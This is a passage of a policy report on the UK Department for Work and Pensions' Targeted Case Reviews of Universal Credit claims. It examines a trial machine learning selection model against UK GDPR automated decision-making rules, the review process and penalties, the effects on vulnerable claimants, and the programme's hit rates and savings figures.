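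These rules apply only when the decision is both "significant" and "based solely on automated processing". A decision is based solely on automated processing when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". To judge this, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to analyse or predict things about someone. A score for the risk that a person's claim is wrong would almost certainly count as profiling.

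The Act does not say what makes involvement meaningful. The regulator set out its view in draft guidance on 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). According to the draft, the person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- have the authority and discretion to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
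- take account of the relevant information behind the decision.

This has to happen for every decision, so it is not enough to make occasional spot checks or to have designed the system. The organisation should also keep a record of what the person did.

The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, and the final version may differ. The regulator said it would withdraw its previous guidance once it had finished the new version. Regulations that took effect on 12 May also require it to produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as Leiu (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making*. Ministers could settle some of the uncertainty, because Article 22D lets them specify, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of human involvement are meaningful and which decisions are significant.

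The Advances model does not fit the draft's test neatly. Caseworkers can approve or refuse a request, and they look at all the available information before they do. But the department's transparency record lists the required training for the tool as ["N/A"]. Concealing that a model made a referral keeps its score from influencing caseworkers, but it also keeps them from understanding the system, so they can hardly take its limitations into account.

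The ICO wrote its test for cases where a person reviews a machine's recommendation, but these caseworkers never see one. They reach their own decision on the evidence, so a person probably is meaningfully involved in a refusal, although no one is involved in the referral.

Using a model instead of rules to select existing claims for review could alter the legal position. Under the draft, a system that applies a simple rule set by a person is not making a decision of its own. On that view, an official who wrote a rule to select certain claims had already made the decision. A machine learning model evaluates each person's information and produces a result that nobody specified in advance. If staff approved its list without checking it, the ICO could regard the selection as the system's own decision.

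Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows computers to make benefits decisions, although Counsel notes that the Act presumes that people are responsible for how those computers operate. The department's promise that staff will decide is therefore partly a policy, which a later government could change.

### Whether selection is a significant decision

If selecting someone for a review is not a significant decision, Articles 22A to 22D do not apply to it, no matter how little human involvement there is.

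The department has a reasonable case that selecting a claim for review is not a significant decision. A review does not itself change the claimant's entitlement, and a member of staff makes any later decision about money. The ICO's examples of legal effects include refusing a benefit and imposing a fine, and opening a check is very different from either. The department also selects some claims at random, and few people would say that it makes a significant decision about each of those claimants. For advances, legitimate requests that the model flagged took a median of one day longer to pay than those approved automatically, which is a fairly small effect.

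HMRC reasoned similarly before its Child Benefit exercise. According to the National Audit Office, it expected eligible families to face only a "small additional administrational burden", but thousands of them then lost payments. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K told Big Issue that the charity sees the Universal Credit review team suspend claims for months. A person made those decisions, but the claimants might never have faced them if their claims had not been selected for review.

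The ICO's draft gives this argument some support. It defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion that may influence what happens to someone, and lists effects on people's finances and access to essential services among the signs that a decision is significant. It also notes that a decision which hardly matters to most people can be significant for someone at risk. An organisation that cannot confidently tell who is at risk should apply the safeguards to everyone.

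The comparison with random selection is also weaker than it looks. Random selection gives every claimant the same chance of review and is unlikely to pick the same person several times in a row. A model may keep picking the same person if the features behind their high score stay the same, unless its developers make sure that a recent review lowers the score.

Selection alone is probably not a significant decision for most claimants, who will answer some questions and keep receiving the same money. It will be significant for some, and the department cannot reliably identify them in advance. Under the draft guidance, that is a good reason to provide the safeguards for everyone unless staff really do make the selection.

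The department wants to keep its selection criteria confidential, which would be hard under those safeguards unless an exemption applied. According to Leiu's summary of the draft, it would have to tell claimants which specific factors influenced their selection. Giving staff a real choice would avoid this conflict, and the records the ICO wants organisations to keep could show whether staff had one. The most useful figure would be the number of claims that the model recommended and staff decided not to review.

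## How a selected claim is reviewed

A claimant usually first hears of a Targeted Case Review through a message in the online journal, the part of a Universal Credit account where claimants and staff write to each other. By then a reviewer, whom the department calls an agent, has looked through the claim. The later stages are broadly the same for everyone, and nothing in Healey's letter suggests that the trial changes them.

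### From the journal message to the interview

*DWP's Targeted Case Review*, an article by Stevens for the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), reports that claimants become eligible for review after six months on Universal Credit. Once the department has selected a claim, an agent previews it. According to the National Audit Office, which observed the process, the agent checks whether the claim is in scope, whether the claimant has complex needs and whether a home visit may be necessary. The agent can make a "warm-up call" before asking for evidence if they are worried about the claimant's welfare or doubt that the claimant will understand the process. The agent can also pause the review, for example if the claimant is in hospital.

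In *Universal Credit Review*, a thread on the disability charity Scope's forum, a claimant posting as charlie72 copied the journal message that opened a review. The agent said the department wanted to make sure the payments were correct, and set a 15-minute slot on 24 July 2025 for a call about what would happen next. She did not say why this claim was chosen.

According to DWP's guide, *If your Universal Credit is reviewed*, every claimant under review must provide proof of identity and bank statements. One forum member told another, charlie72, to expect a request for about four months of statements. Depending on the claim, the agent may also ask for documents about housing costs, earnings, self-employment, savings, childcare, children, student finance or caring responsibilities. DWP does not accept edited statements, so claimants cannot black out payments unrelated to their entitlement.

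Claimants have two weeks to send the evidence, and most upload it. The National Audit Office says agents can send reminders to people who seem to need help meeting the deadline. DWP warns in its guide that payments will stop if the documents do not arrive, but it does not mention the two-week deadline. Claimants presumably learn about it from the journal.

The agent then goes through the documents, prepares questions and interviews the claimant by telephone. At this point a general suspicion can become a specific question, such as whether a monthly transfer to an account the claimant has never mentioned is going into undeclared savings or to a grown-up daughter. In 2024-25 each agent completed an average of 1.07 reviews a day, so a typical review takes most of one working day in total.

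Some agents work for TP, a contractor formerly called Teleperformance. They can collect the evidence and interview the claimant, but must pass the claim to the department's own staff if it needs a decision about entitlement. The civil servant who makes that decision may never have spoken to the claimant.

### The legal powers

The department gets its powers to demand evidence and stop payments from two sets of regulations. The first is the Universal Credit, Personal Independence Payment, Jobseeker's Allowance and Employment and Support Allowance (Claims and Payments) Regulations 2013. The second has the same title, but with "Decisions and Appeals" in the brackets.

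| Regulation | What it allows | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and Payments, regulation 38 | The department can require information or evidence about an existing award | See regulation 45 |
| Decisions and Appeals, regulation 44 | The department can suspend payment while there is a question about entitlement | No fixed limit |
| Decisions and Appeals, regulation 45 | The department can suspend payment if the claimant does not supply the evidence | 14 days after the department sends the request, or longer if it agrees |
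| Decisions and Appeals, regulation 47 | Entitlement can end if the claimant still has not complied after a full suspension | More than one month |

Agents allow two weeks, the shortest period the regulations permit. A claimant can ask for more time, and can also comply by showing that a document does not exist or is impossible to get.

DWP says in its guide that it will stop payments during a review only if the claimant does not provide the documents, misses the telephone appointment or is not eligible for Universal Credit. Regulation 44 gives it a wider power, allowing it to suspend payments whenever there is a question about entitlement. The Risk Review Team, another part of DWP, seems to have relied much more on suspension. In *Risky business*, Stevens describes claimants who went without their benefit for months after the department flagged them as a high fraud risk and the team took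 over their claims.

If entitlement ends under regulation 47, it ends from the date of the suspension. A claimant's failure to respond does not prove that the earlier payments were wrong. In *RA v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2024), the Upper Tribunal ruled that a man's failure to verify his identity again when the department asked did not create an overpayment going back to the start of his claim.

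### What a review can lead to

Agents found something wrong in about one in five of the cases they completed in 2024-25 (187,800 of 923,630), according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). Agents enter these results by hand, and the department acknowledges that they can make mistakes.

If a claimant has received too little, the department increases future payments and may make up the shortfall. If a claimant has received too much, the department reduces future payments and can recover the overpayment, usually through deductions. Section 71ZB of the Social Security Administration Act 1992 allows it to recover overpaid Universal Credit even when its own staff caused the error.

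How far back a correction goes depends on why the award was wrong. CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) explains that the department can "revise" a decision based on an error of fact or law, which changes the award from the date of that decision. If the decision was right at first but the claimant's circumstances changed later, the department "supersedes" it instead. For example, if a review in November finds that a partner moved in with the claimant the previous March, the correction should run from March, even if the claim began three years earlier.

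The department has said it will correct wrong claims "retrospectively". Stevens argues that such a blanket policy could be unlawful, because revision always needs a legal ground. The department took the same approach when it rechecked claims from the early months of the pandemic, and CPAG knows of claimants who successfully challenged those decisions at a tribunal. The department did not appeal further in those cases.

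If an overpayment results from carelessness, or from failing to report something without a reasonable excuse, the department can also add a civil penalty of £50. According to *Civil Penalties for benefit overpayments*, a guide by the charity Turn2us, the overpayment must be at least £65.01, and each overpayment can bring only one such penalty.

An agent who suspects fraud refers the claim to the department's counter-fraud team. DWP's *Penalties policy in respect of social security fraud and error* lists prosecution, recovery of the proceeds of crime and a temporary loss of benefit among the possible consequences of a fraud case. Instead of prosecuting, the department can offer an "administrative penalty" of half the overpayment, up to £5,000, which DWP says the claimant accepts without admitting fraud. Someone overpaid £2,000 would owe £2,050 with a civil penalty and £3,000 with an administrative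 one.

### The penalties that the department rescinded

The department should offer an administrative penalty only if its investigators have enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. In many cases it offered one without that evidence. On 10 August, Dunton (2026) reported in *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* that the department was refunding almost 200 penalties from 2023-24 and 2024-25. The department had disclosed the problem in its annual report after reviewing its cases.

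The department rescinded 128 of the 567 penalties from the first year and 69 of the 272 from the second, a total of 197 out of 839, or 23%, citing procedural errors, insufficient evidence and a failure to consider all the circumstances. A spokesperson called this "a small number of cases", although the proportion is not small. The claimants still have to repay the overpayments. The department would not tell Dunton how much it was refunding, but the minimum and maximum penalties put the total between £68,950 and £985,000.

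All of these claimants had accepted their penalties, some presumably because they feared a trial, so their acceptance was poor evidence that the department had a good case. The department has since retrained its criminal investigators and brought in more independent senior decision-makers.

It is not public whether any of the 197 penalties arose from Targeted Case Reviews. Some could have, since agents refer suspected fraud to investigators, but reviews rarely, if ever, lead to such penalties. Even if every penalty in 2024-25 had started with a review, there would have been only about one penalty for every 690 reviews that found something wrong. The number of penalties also fell while the number of reviews grew rapidly, and was down to 68 in 2025-26. The refunds are therefore better evidence about fraud investigations than about the reviews.

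### Challenging the result, or the selection

A claimant who disagrees with a decision about entitlement must first ask the department to look at it again, normally within one month. This step is called mandatory reconsideration. If the department does not change the decision, the claimant normally has another month to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the department and can replace the decision with its own. A further appeal on points of law can be made to the Upper Tribunal.

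Suspension is harder to challenge. Stevens notes that claimants have no right of appeal against it and that the legal remedy is judicial review, in which a court considers whether a public body has acted lawfully. Claimants can appeal only when the department makes a decision about entitlement, such as ending the claim. A claimant with no money coming in may therefore have to wait for a worse decision before being able to appeal.

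Claimants have no right of appeal against selection, because opening a review does not decide what anyone is entitled to. An appeal against the result would not settle whether the department had good reason to choose the claim, since the tribunal considers only whether the award is right. In principle, a claimant could seek judicial review of the selection method, for example on the ground that it discriminates unlawfully, but that would be difficult without knowing the criteria, which the department keeps confidential.

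Claimants can complain to the department and then to the Independent Case Examiner, which may help if the problem is the timing of a review. The department's practice is to leave at least six months between reviews, according to Disability News Service. The department started a new review of the woman in Bristol less than three months after her last one. It apologised after she complained, but resumed the review in March 2026. It ruled out further reviews only in November, on the day the examiner upheld a later complaint from her.

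Researchers have only begun to study whether the programme as a whole treats people fairly. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the reviews, combines legal analysis with 22 interviews with claimants. It raises significant questions about how the department can keep the process fair.

### How the department chose claims before the trial

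The department first selected claims for review at random. UC Programme Board's *Targeted Case Review*, an internal update from June 2022, mentions about 180 completed reviews of randomly chosen claims. Tests on targeted claims were to begin the same month. The Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, the department's data analysis unit for fraud and error, would choose these claims using its "risk rules". The project team planned to compare how often the targeted and random claims were wrong, and how much money was involved, to find "the most lucrative".

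According to the update, the rules identified riskier behaviour without pointing to a specific type of fraud or error. Agents were therefore already opening some reviews without a particular suspicion four years before the trial of the selection model.

Stevens reports that Targeted Case Review started with the lower-risk claims still in payment from the pandemic, when the department temporarily eased its checks on new claims. The data unit used automation and data matching to refer cases for review. A separate exercise rechecked the 900,000 awards from the period of eased checks that the unit considered riskiest.

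These references to risk seem to conflict with Western's statement in December 2024 that "algorithm driven risk scoring" played no part in selection. Both could be accurate, because a rule can select every claim with a certain feature without scoring any of them. But Stevens also notes that the data unit's wider work included scoring benefit claims for risk. The published documents do not show whether those scores ever influenced which claims were selected for review.

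By July 2023 the department was already planning to use machine learning to target the reviews better. Stevens, citing a freedom of information response, reports that the programme uses sensitive data, or data that could reveal sensitive facts, a category that includes health and racial origin. An agent may need such data to check an award, so this does not show that the old rules used it to select claims.

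### From seven agents to six thousand

The programme began in February 2022 with seven agents at one site. It had 37 trained agents by June and nearly 900 by the following March. The table combines the National Audit Office's staffing figures with DWP's count of reviews.

| Year | Agents (full-time equivalent) | Reviews completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | 946 | 24,180 |
| 2023-24 | 3,039 | 202,130 |
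| 2024-25 | 6,061 | 923,630 |

In 2023-24 the department concluded that it could not recruit enough agents while also hiring the work coaches it needed for a growing number of claimants. It also expected problems finding office space. In June 2024 it gave TP a contract that can run until June 2028. By January 2025 the company had around 2,600 full-time equivalent agents on the programme.

TP reviewed nearly 155,000 cases between September 2024 and March 2025 for around £42 million, or roughly £270 each. By then the whole programme had cost £358 million, or about £310 per review. The department's staff make the entitlement decisions in TP's cases, and the overall figure includes the cost of building up the programme, so the difference does not show that contractors are cheaper.

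The department planned to end the reviews in April 2030, but the 2025 Budget extended them to April 2031, according to the UK government's *Budget 2025 Policy Costings* (2025). Unless the department renews or replaces TP's contract, it will have to run almost three years of the programme without the company. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website's summary of a Public Accounts Committee report, puts planned spending at £300 million to £400 million a year. PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reported that the Budget also introduced reviews of Pension Credit, a benefit for older people on low incomes.

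At the 2024-25 rate, agents would complete another 5.5 million reviews between April 2025 and April 2031, bringing the total to about 6.7 million. That is below the 8 million Stevens gives as the department's earlier aim, but close to the number of claims now in payment. Many claimants will still avoid a review, because claims end, new ones begin and agents review some more than once. But for people who stay on Universal Credit for years, ranking claims by risk may affect when and how often they face a review more than whether they ever face one.

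## What reviews do to claimants

A review takes up a claimant's time and causes worry even if it finds nothing wrong. According to DWP's figures, about 736,000 reviews in 2024-25 found no error, roughly four for every one that did. Early in the programme, Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023) accepted in *Targeted case reviews* that the government has a legitimate interest in reducing error and recovering money. They thought the main difficulty was doing this on a large enough scale to be effective without harming claimants.

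### Research with claimants

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 22 people, all of whom had been through a review. The researchers are concerned about fairness partly because similar programmes abroad have led to what they call systemic failures of administrative justice.

Interviews on this scale can show what goes wrong and how one problem leads to another, but not how common those problems are. If a problem affected one reviewed claimant in ten, a random group of 22 would include no one affected about 10% of the time. If it affected one in a hundred, which would still mean some 9,000 reviews a year, the group would include no one affected 80% of the time. Interviewees are also rarely a random group. People with a grievance may be keener to talk, while those who found the review hardest may not feel able to.

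A second publication, *Millions Reviewed*, followed in September 2026. It came out of a two-year project on the rollout of the reviews and claimants' experience of them. The Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School ran the project with the Welfare Benefits Unit, a York charity that trains benefits advisers, and the Legal Education Foundation funded it. The subtitle refers to making the process "fairer", so the researchers presumably want to reform the reviews rather than abolish them. The project also produced a video and two guides for advisers to share with clients.

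The article by Bennett and colleagues also comes from York Law School. The two publications may draw on some of the same interviews, so it would be unwise to count them as independent evidence.

### Where the strain comes from

Claimants often do not know why the department chose them for review. In *UC Reviews*, a thread on a forum for welfare rights advisers, Evenson of the Blackpool Centre for Unemployed asked whether Universal Credit carried out random spot checks. Evenson's client had claimed for years without problems, and the journal message said only "we are reviewing your claim". If an adviser cannot tell whether a review is routine or a sign of suspicion, most claimants probably can't either.

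The selection model could make it harder to tell claimants why they were chosen for review, because a risk score is harder to explain than a simple rule. The department could still tell people whether it had chosen them at random, without revealing its criteria. That would reassure some claimants but worry the others.

The documents are another source of strain. The Resident, a local news site, reported in 2024 that the department was asking for statements from every account a claimant held, including PayPal and gambling accounts that can hold money. Several months of transactions can reveal much that is irrelevant to entitlement, such as a donation to a church or a payment to a clinic. They also show the names of friends and relatives who have sent money. The department refuses edited statements because a claimant could black out a payment that matters, so an agent sees every transaction.

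One claimant has gone to court in Scotland over the demand for unredacted transaction data in a routine claim review. According to the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Q for Judicial Review* (2026), Q, who had no lawyer, also alleges that the department failed to follow its own procedures, and that this led to a suspension and a threat to close the claim. The court gave permission for the case to proceed on 28 April 2026, which means a judge saw a real prospect of success, and listed a hearing for 20 and 21 August. The outcome does not appear to be public, but a ruling against the department could affect what agents ask for in every review, however the claim was selected.

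Two weeks is a short time to send the evidence for anyone who needs help, though it may be plenty for someone who banks online and checks the journal often. In June 2026 Rick Burgess, co-chair of the Disabled People's Organisations Forum England, told the Work and Pensions Committee, the MPs who oversee the department, that people in Greater Manchester were waiting three to four months for help from Citizens Advice (*Safeguarding Vulnerable Claimants*, hearing transcript, 2026). A claimant joining that queue would reach the deadline, and probably the end of the review, before seeing an adviser.

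Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the same hearing that whatever makes people miss an appointment often also stops them from explaining why. Someone in hospital, for example, may miss both the telephone call and the journal message asking for a reason. She was talking about sanctions, benefit cuts for failing to meet a condition, but reviews rely on the same journal and telephone. Daphne Hall of the National Association of Welfare Rights Advisers said that neither suits people whose first language is British Sign Language, and that officials wrongly assumed these claimants could manage with written English.

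Under DWP's staff guidance, *Universal Credit Claim Review*, agents are to help claimants upload evidence such as bank statements. But the department may not know how promptly agents provide this help. Stevens cites a 2023 freedom of information response in which the department said it did not record how long it took to contact claimants under review.

The fear of losing the money underlies all this. Payments can stop if the evidence does not arrive, and people who remember earlier crackdowns have some reason to expect that theirs will. Stevens reports that when the Risk Review Team was suspending claims, Kate Osamor MP told a parliamentary debate that 29 of her constituents had contacted her about suspended payments. Those suspensions came from a separate process aimed at suspected fraud, so they are not evidence of what usually happens in a Targeted Case Review. But a claimant who receives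 an unexplained message from the department cannot be expected to know the difference. Publishing the share of reviews that lead to a suspension would help people judge the risk.

### Repeat reviews and the six-month gap

The department is supposed to leave six months between reviews, which seems to mean from the end of one to the start of the next. This is a fairly weak limit. If each review took two months, a claimant could spend a quarter of the time under review without the department breaking its rule.

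The best-documented test of the rule is the case of the woman in Bristol whom Disability News Service calls Jane. She is 64 and stopped work because of ill health. The department had known about her history of suicidal thoughts since 2018.

Her first review ran from August 2024 to July 2025 and looked at income from a lodger and the service charges on her flat. The distress it caused led her to try to take her own life, according to the report, and her GP told the department that she was a suicide risk. The review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. After she complained, the Independent Case Examiner found that the department had given her wrong advice about service charges, and ordered it to apologise and pay her £250.

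The next review began within three months and stopped when she complained. It restarted in March 2026, despite a further warning from her GP, and finished on 20 May. Another began on 12 November, less than six months later. The examiner then upheld her second complaint, about the unanswered requests to speak to the welfare team, and recommended a further apology and £100.

No source shows that the selection model chose Jane's claim for any of these reviews, and the claim could equally have been selected by a rule or at random.

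The department broke its own rule twice in this case, but the case doesn't show how often it does so for other people. Even if it kept the gap in 999 cases out of 1,000, the programme is so large that there could be hundreds of breaches a year. The restart in March is perhaps more revealing than the breaches, because the department followed its rule and still went ahead with a review that her doctor had warned against. By then, more than six months had passed since the end of the first review.

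### Safeguards for vulnerable claimants

Most protections in a review begin after a claim is selected, when an agent looks for complex needs and can offer a call, a home visit or a pause. According to Stevens, the department says its agents "work closely with vulnerable customers to support them through the process".

A CPAG article on claimants' deaths describes a further safeguard, a commitment to pause and hold a case conference when the department is about to stop a vulnerable claimant's benefit and cannot reach them by telephone or home visit. This should protect people who have stopped responding, but it would have done little for Jane, who contacted the department repeatedly and struggled to get an answer.

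In June 2026 the Work and Pensions Committee heard evidence on how well the wider system was working. The four witnesses came from outside the department, which had nobody there to respond, and they spoke about benefits in general and seldom mentioned reviews. Some of their evidence was positive. Hall welcomed a new banner at the top of the online journal that shows staff a claimant's additional support needs. Burgess mentioned the appointment of a safeguarding nurse, and Professor Michael Preston-Shoot, who represents the boards that coordinate adult safeguarding locally, described good cooperation with the department's specialist leads.

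Hall's main reservation was that only staff can fill in the banner. An adviser can press them to add something, but a claimant without one may not know the banner exists. Staff also overlook it. She described a man whom the jobcentre called in for a face-to-face interview despite a warning against them on his record. An agent who checks conscientiously for signs of vulnerability during a review may therefore find the banner empty, and even a completed one may not change how the claimant is treated.

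Training was also incomplete. Burgess said the department was rolling out basic safeguarding training to all staff, while Hall said the training was not mandatory, which she found "unbelievable" for people who deal with the public. Both could be true if the department was offering the training to everyone without requiring it. Preston-Shoot thought early momentum had slowed, perhaps because of the size of the task. He had not seen the steep rise in referrals to local authorities that he would expect if staff were recognising more people at risk.

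Selman said the department was concentrating on how staff respond once a concern arises, and paying less attention to whether its own policies cause harm. For reviews, checking the policies for harm would mean asking how a two-week deadline or a repeat selection affects someone who is already unwell, before an agent has to deal with the consequences.

The department had accepted only four of the 21 recommendations in the committee's May 2025 report on safeguarding. On making information more accessible, it replied that doing so might overload people. Burgess answered that inaccessible information and too much information were different problems, and that the department's letters often buried the essential point on the second of four pages.

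Some of the disagreement is about evidence that outsiders cannot see. The committee's chair, Debbie Abrahams, said that the department had carried out more than 240 internal reviews of deaths and serious harm among claimants since 2020. This does not mean that the benefits system caused all of these cases, or that Targeted Case Reviews played a part in any. Preston-Shoot said he did not get to see the reviews. The department publishes a digest, *Learning and improving from serious cases 2023/24*, which has a section on Universal Credit, but he wanted access to the reviews themselves to check whether the department was learning from them.

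Lack of staff time may also explain missed warnings. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming 'vulnerable' claimants* (2026) covers a union's claim that understaffing leads to poor support and inappropriate sanctions. Unions have an interest in arguing for more staff, but Burgess also told MPs about work coaches with over 200 clients each. Review agents have more time per case, since each completes only about one review a day. They should have time to read a GP's warning, but they can act on it only if it reaches them and they have the authority to call off the review.

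Hall also described a check similar to a review. Universal Credit can ask claimants to log on and tick a box to confirm that nothing has changed. If they miss it, she said, the system suspends their money automatically, and a member of staff looks at the case only afterwards. This check appears to be separate from Targeted Case Review, and may be an early form of the periodic redeclaration that the department was planning in 2025. Healey's assurance that staff decide on suspensions concerned the selection model, so it would not cover these suspensions.

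### When a review helps the claimant

DWP argues that reviews protect claimants as well as public money. When it announced in 2025 that it had blocked more than £1 billion of incorrect payments, it described the programme as a "drive to stop people falling into financial difficulties". The argument is partly right, because finding an overpayment early limits the debt. Someone overpaid by £150 a month because of an unreported change would owe £450 if a review found the error after three months, and £5,400 if it took three years.

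The £1 billion is what the government would save, though, not the amount of debt claimants would avoid. The claimant in this example avoids a larger debt but has £150 a month less to live on while repaying the smaller one. The department can waive a debt, including one that its own mistake caused, but Selman told the Work and Pensions Committee that the number of waivers for Universal Credit was "vanishingly small". If officials waived debts more often, a review that uncovered the department's own error would be much less threatening to claimants.

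Some claimants gain from a review because it finds that they have been underpaid. The department's official aim is to find both overpaid and underpaid claims, but its financial target is to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, and raising an award saves nothing. A model trained to find the largest savings would tend to rank underpaid claimants low, so reviews would find them by chance. If the department wants the model to help these claimants, it has to count underpayments as errors when it trains and evaluates the model.

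### Whether better selection would lower the burden

A more accurate model could spare many people a review that finds no error. If two in five reviews found an error instead of one in five, the department could find as many errors as in 2024-25 with about 470,000 reviews. Roughly 282,000 of those would find nothing, which is 454,000 fewer than in 2024-25.

This depends on the department doing fewer reviews. If it kept its agents just as busy, around 554,000 reviews would still find no errors, and the rest of the improvement would go into finding more errors. The department seems more likely to keep its agents busy, given the savings target and the number of agents it has recruited. Claimants whose awards are right would still benefit, but less than the model's accuracy might suggest.

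Accuracy also does not determine how the remaining reviews are shared out. Suppose 100 claims all stay in payment for six years and the department reviews 13 a year, which is about the current rate. The scores never change in the second and third rows of this table.

| How the department selects | Claims reviewed at least once in six years | Average number of reviews for those claims |
|---|---|---|
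| At random each year | 57 | 1.4 |
| The highest scores each year | 13 | 6 |
| The highest scores, with no repeat in the next two years | 39 | 2 |

Each method produces 78 reviews, but under the second they all fall on 13 claimants. The six-month gap does not prevent this, because yearly reviews comply with the rule. Real scores would change as people's circumstances did, so reviews would be less concentrated in practice. But some features that could raise a score, such as self-employment or a complicated tenancy, can last for years.

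With a longer ban on reselection, the department would have to review claims with lower scores, which should contain fewer errors, and some recently checked claims would go wrong during the ban. As a compromise, the department could protect people for two years after a review that finds nothing, unless a data match reveals a specific discrepancy. An agent could then explain to the claimant why they faced a second review.

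Developers could instead give the model the date and result of the last review and let it learn how much a clean result should lower the score. This is more flexible than a fixed rule, but it needs many examples of claims that staff have reviewed more than once. There may not be enough yet, because the programme reached a large scale only in 2024-25. A fixed rule is also easier for claimants to understand and for outsiders to check.

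Vulnerable claimants need different treatment, because a review may harm them even if their high score is accurate. It would be better to let the person who selects claims see the vulnerability marker and delay the review, or arrange support before the first message goes out, than to exempt everyone with a marker. An exemption would let their errors grow into debts and leave their underpayments undiscovered.

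## Whether a model finds more wrong payments

In its first three years, Targeted Case Review found something wrong in 21% of the claims it checked, which is the rate the selection model has to improve on. According to the DWP's management information of May 2025, agents recorded "incorrectness" in 243,600 of the 1,149,940 reviews they completed from 2022-23 to 2024-25. Incorrectness includes underpaid claims as well as overpaid ones, and a claim counts the same whether it is £5 or £5,000 out.

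### A falling hit rate

There was a steady decline that the average does not show. The last two columns of this table divide the department's stated savings by its count of reviews and by its count of wrong claims.

| Year | Hit rate | Savings claimed | Savings per review | Savings per wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | 32% | £37 million | £1,530 | £4,850 |
| 2023-24 | 24% | £230 million | £1,140 | £4,770 |
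| 2024-25 | 20% | £901 million | £980 | £4,800 |

The department saved about £4,800 per wrong claim found in each year, so savings per review fell almost entirely because a smaller share of the claims it reviewed were wrong.

There are several possible reasons for the fall. Errors were becoming less common. The Universal Credit overpayment rate fell from 12.4% in 2023-24 to 9.7% in 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office. The programme also grew more than fourfold in that year, so it probably had to review claims that looked less suspicious. Many of the agents were also new and may have missed errors. A better selection method could help only with the second of these problems.

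The auditors said the department had expected a hit rate of 24% in 2024-25. Yet the programme's savings over the three years were 11% above expectations. Either agents completed more reviews than planned, or they found larger errors than expected.

The department's statisticians find something wrong in 24 of every 100 Universal Credit claims they pick at random, while a programme meant to target riskier claims found something wrong in only 20. This is weak evidence that the rules do worse than random selection, because the statisticians' figure is for a different year, their specialist team may well be more thorough, and the reviews leave out people in their first six months on the benefit. But it does make 20% an unreliable benchmark, because a model that found something wrong in 24% of claims would look like an improvement and might be no better than random selection.

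### What the savings figures cover

When an agent corrects an overpaid claim, the department counts as savings both the past overpayment it has detected and an estimate of the future overpayments it has prevented. It calculates the estimate by multiplying the monthly error by an assumed duration. If the error is £150 a month and the assumed duration is 20 months (an invented figure), the estimate is £3,000. The true saving would be smaller if the claimant had been about to report the change in their circumstances anyway, or to leave Universal Credit.

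The DWP reports its total savings up to March 2025 in two ways. The total is £1,168 million if all the savings from an error count in the month the agent found it. Counting each prevented payment in the month it would have gone out gives £581 million, with the rest counted in later years. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

The department has since claimed that it has saved £1.7 billion so far and will save about £13 billion by the end of the decade. If reviews had continued at the 2024-25 rate, the total on the first timetable should have passed £2 billion by March 2026, so the £1.7 billion was more likely counted on the second timetable. The £13 billion figure presumably comes from the programme's aim of saving £13.6 billion by March 2030.

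To meet that aim on the first timetable, the department would have to save roughly £2.5 billion a year from April 2025, nearly three times what it saved in 2024-25. It had finished recruiting agents by April 2025. If they completed 1.2 million reviews a year and each wrong claim was still worth £4,800, the hit rate would have to be a little over 40%. The department may count the £13.6 billion differently, but on any plausible count it has a strong financial reason to look for a better way to choose claims.

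Forecasts for the programme have changed before. In its *TCR Update* (2022), the Department for Work and Pensions expected to spend £500 million and recover about £3 billion, a return of 6 to 1. By March 2025 the programme had cost £358 million, which gives a return of 3.3 to 1 on the first timetable and 1.6 to 1 on the second. Recruitment and training costs come early, so the ratio should improve. In December 2025 Sir Peter Schofield had to correct what he had told MPs about the expected returns on the reviews, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

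The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, provides some outside check on such forecasts. The Treasury official Conrad Smewing told a Public Accounts Committee hearing that the office judges how effective the department's measures will be from how effective they have been in the past (*Government use of data analytics*, 2026). A new selection method has no such record, so the results of the live test could matter to the public finances as well as to the department.

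A third figure, £14.6 billion, is easy to confuse with the programme's target. In the written parliamentary answer of 22 October, Lilian Greenwood gave it as the gross savings the government has committed to since the autumn Budget of 2024 from all its work on fraud, error and debt, up to the end of 2030-31. That work includes up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff, reviews of Pension Credit, new powers under the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, and the extension of Targeted Case Review. Because the two targets start at different times and end a year apart, subtracting one from the other would not show what the rest of the work is expected to save.

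### Fewer reviews or more errors

This example uses an invented hit rate of 30% to show the possible effect of an improvement. Nothing published suggests that the selection model achieves that rate.

| Hit rate | Reviews | Wrong payments found | Correct claims reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1,000,000 | 210,000 | 790,000 |
| 30%, finding the same number of errors | 700,000 | 210,000 | 490,000 |
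| 30%, doing the same number of reviews | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 700,000 |

With the better model, the department could leave 300,000 more people alone or find 90,000 more wrong payments.

The second option is worth more financially. At the programme's average cost of about £310 a review, 300,000 fewer reviews would save £93 million. Finding 90,000 more wrong claims, at £4,800 each, would be worth £432 million on the department's measure. By the same arithmetic, reviews pay for themselves if more than about 6.5% of them find a wrong claim, so even a fairly poor method of selection would appear to be good value. The calculation leaves out the time and worry of people whose claims are correct.

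The example assumes that the model finds errors of the usual size. If it reached 30% by finding many small mistakes that the rules had missed, the extra savings would be lower and could disappear.

### What a sound live test needs

A sound test would compare the model with both random selection and the current rules. The first comparison would show whether the model has learned anything about which claims are wrong, and the second whether it is worth switching from the rules. Suppose random selection found errors in 24% of the claims it picked, the rules in 20% and the model in 24%. A test against the rules alone would favour the model, even though the department could do equally well by selecting claims at random.

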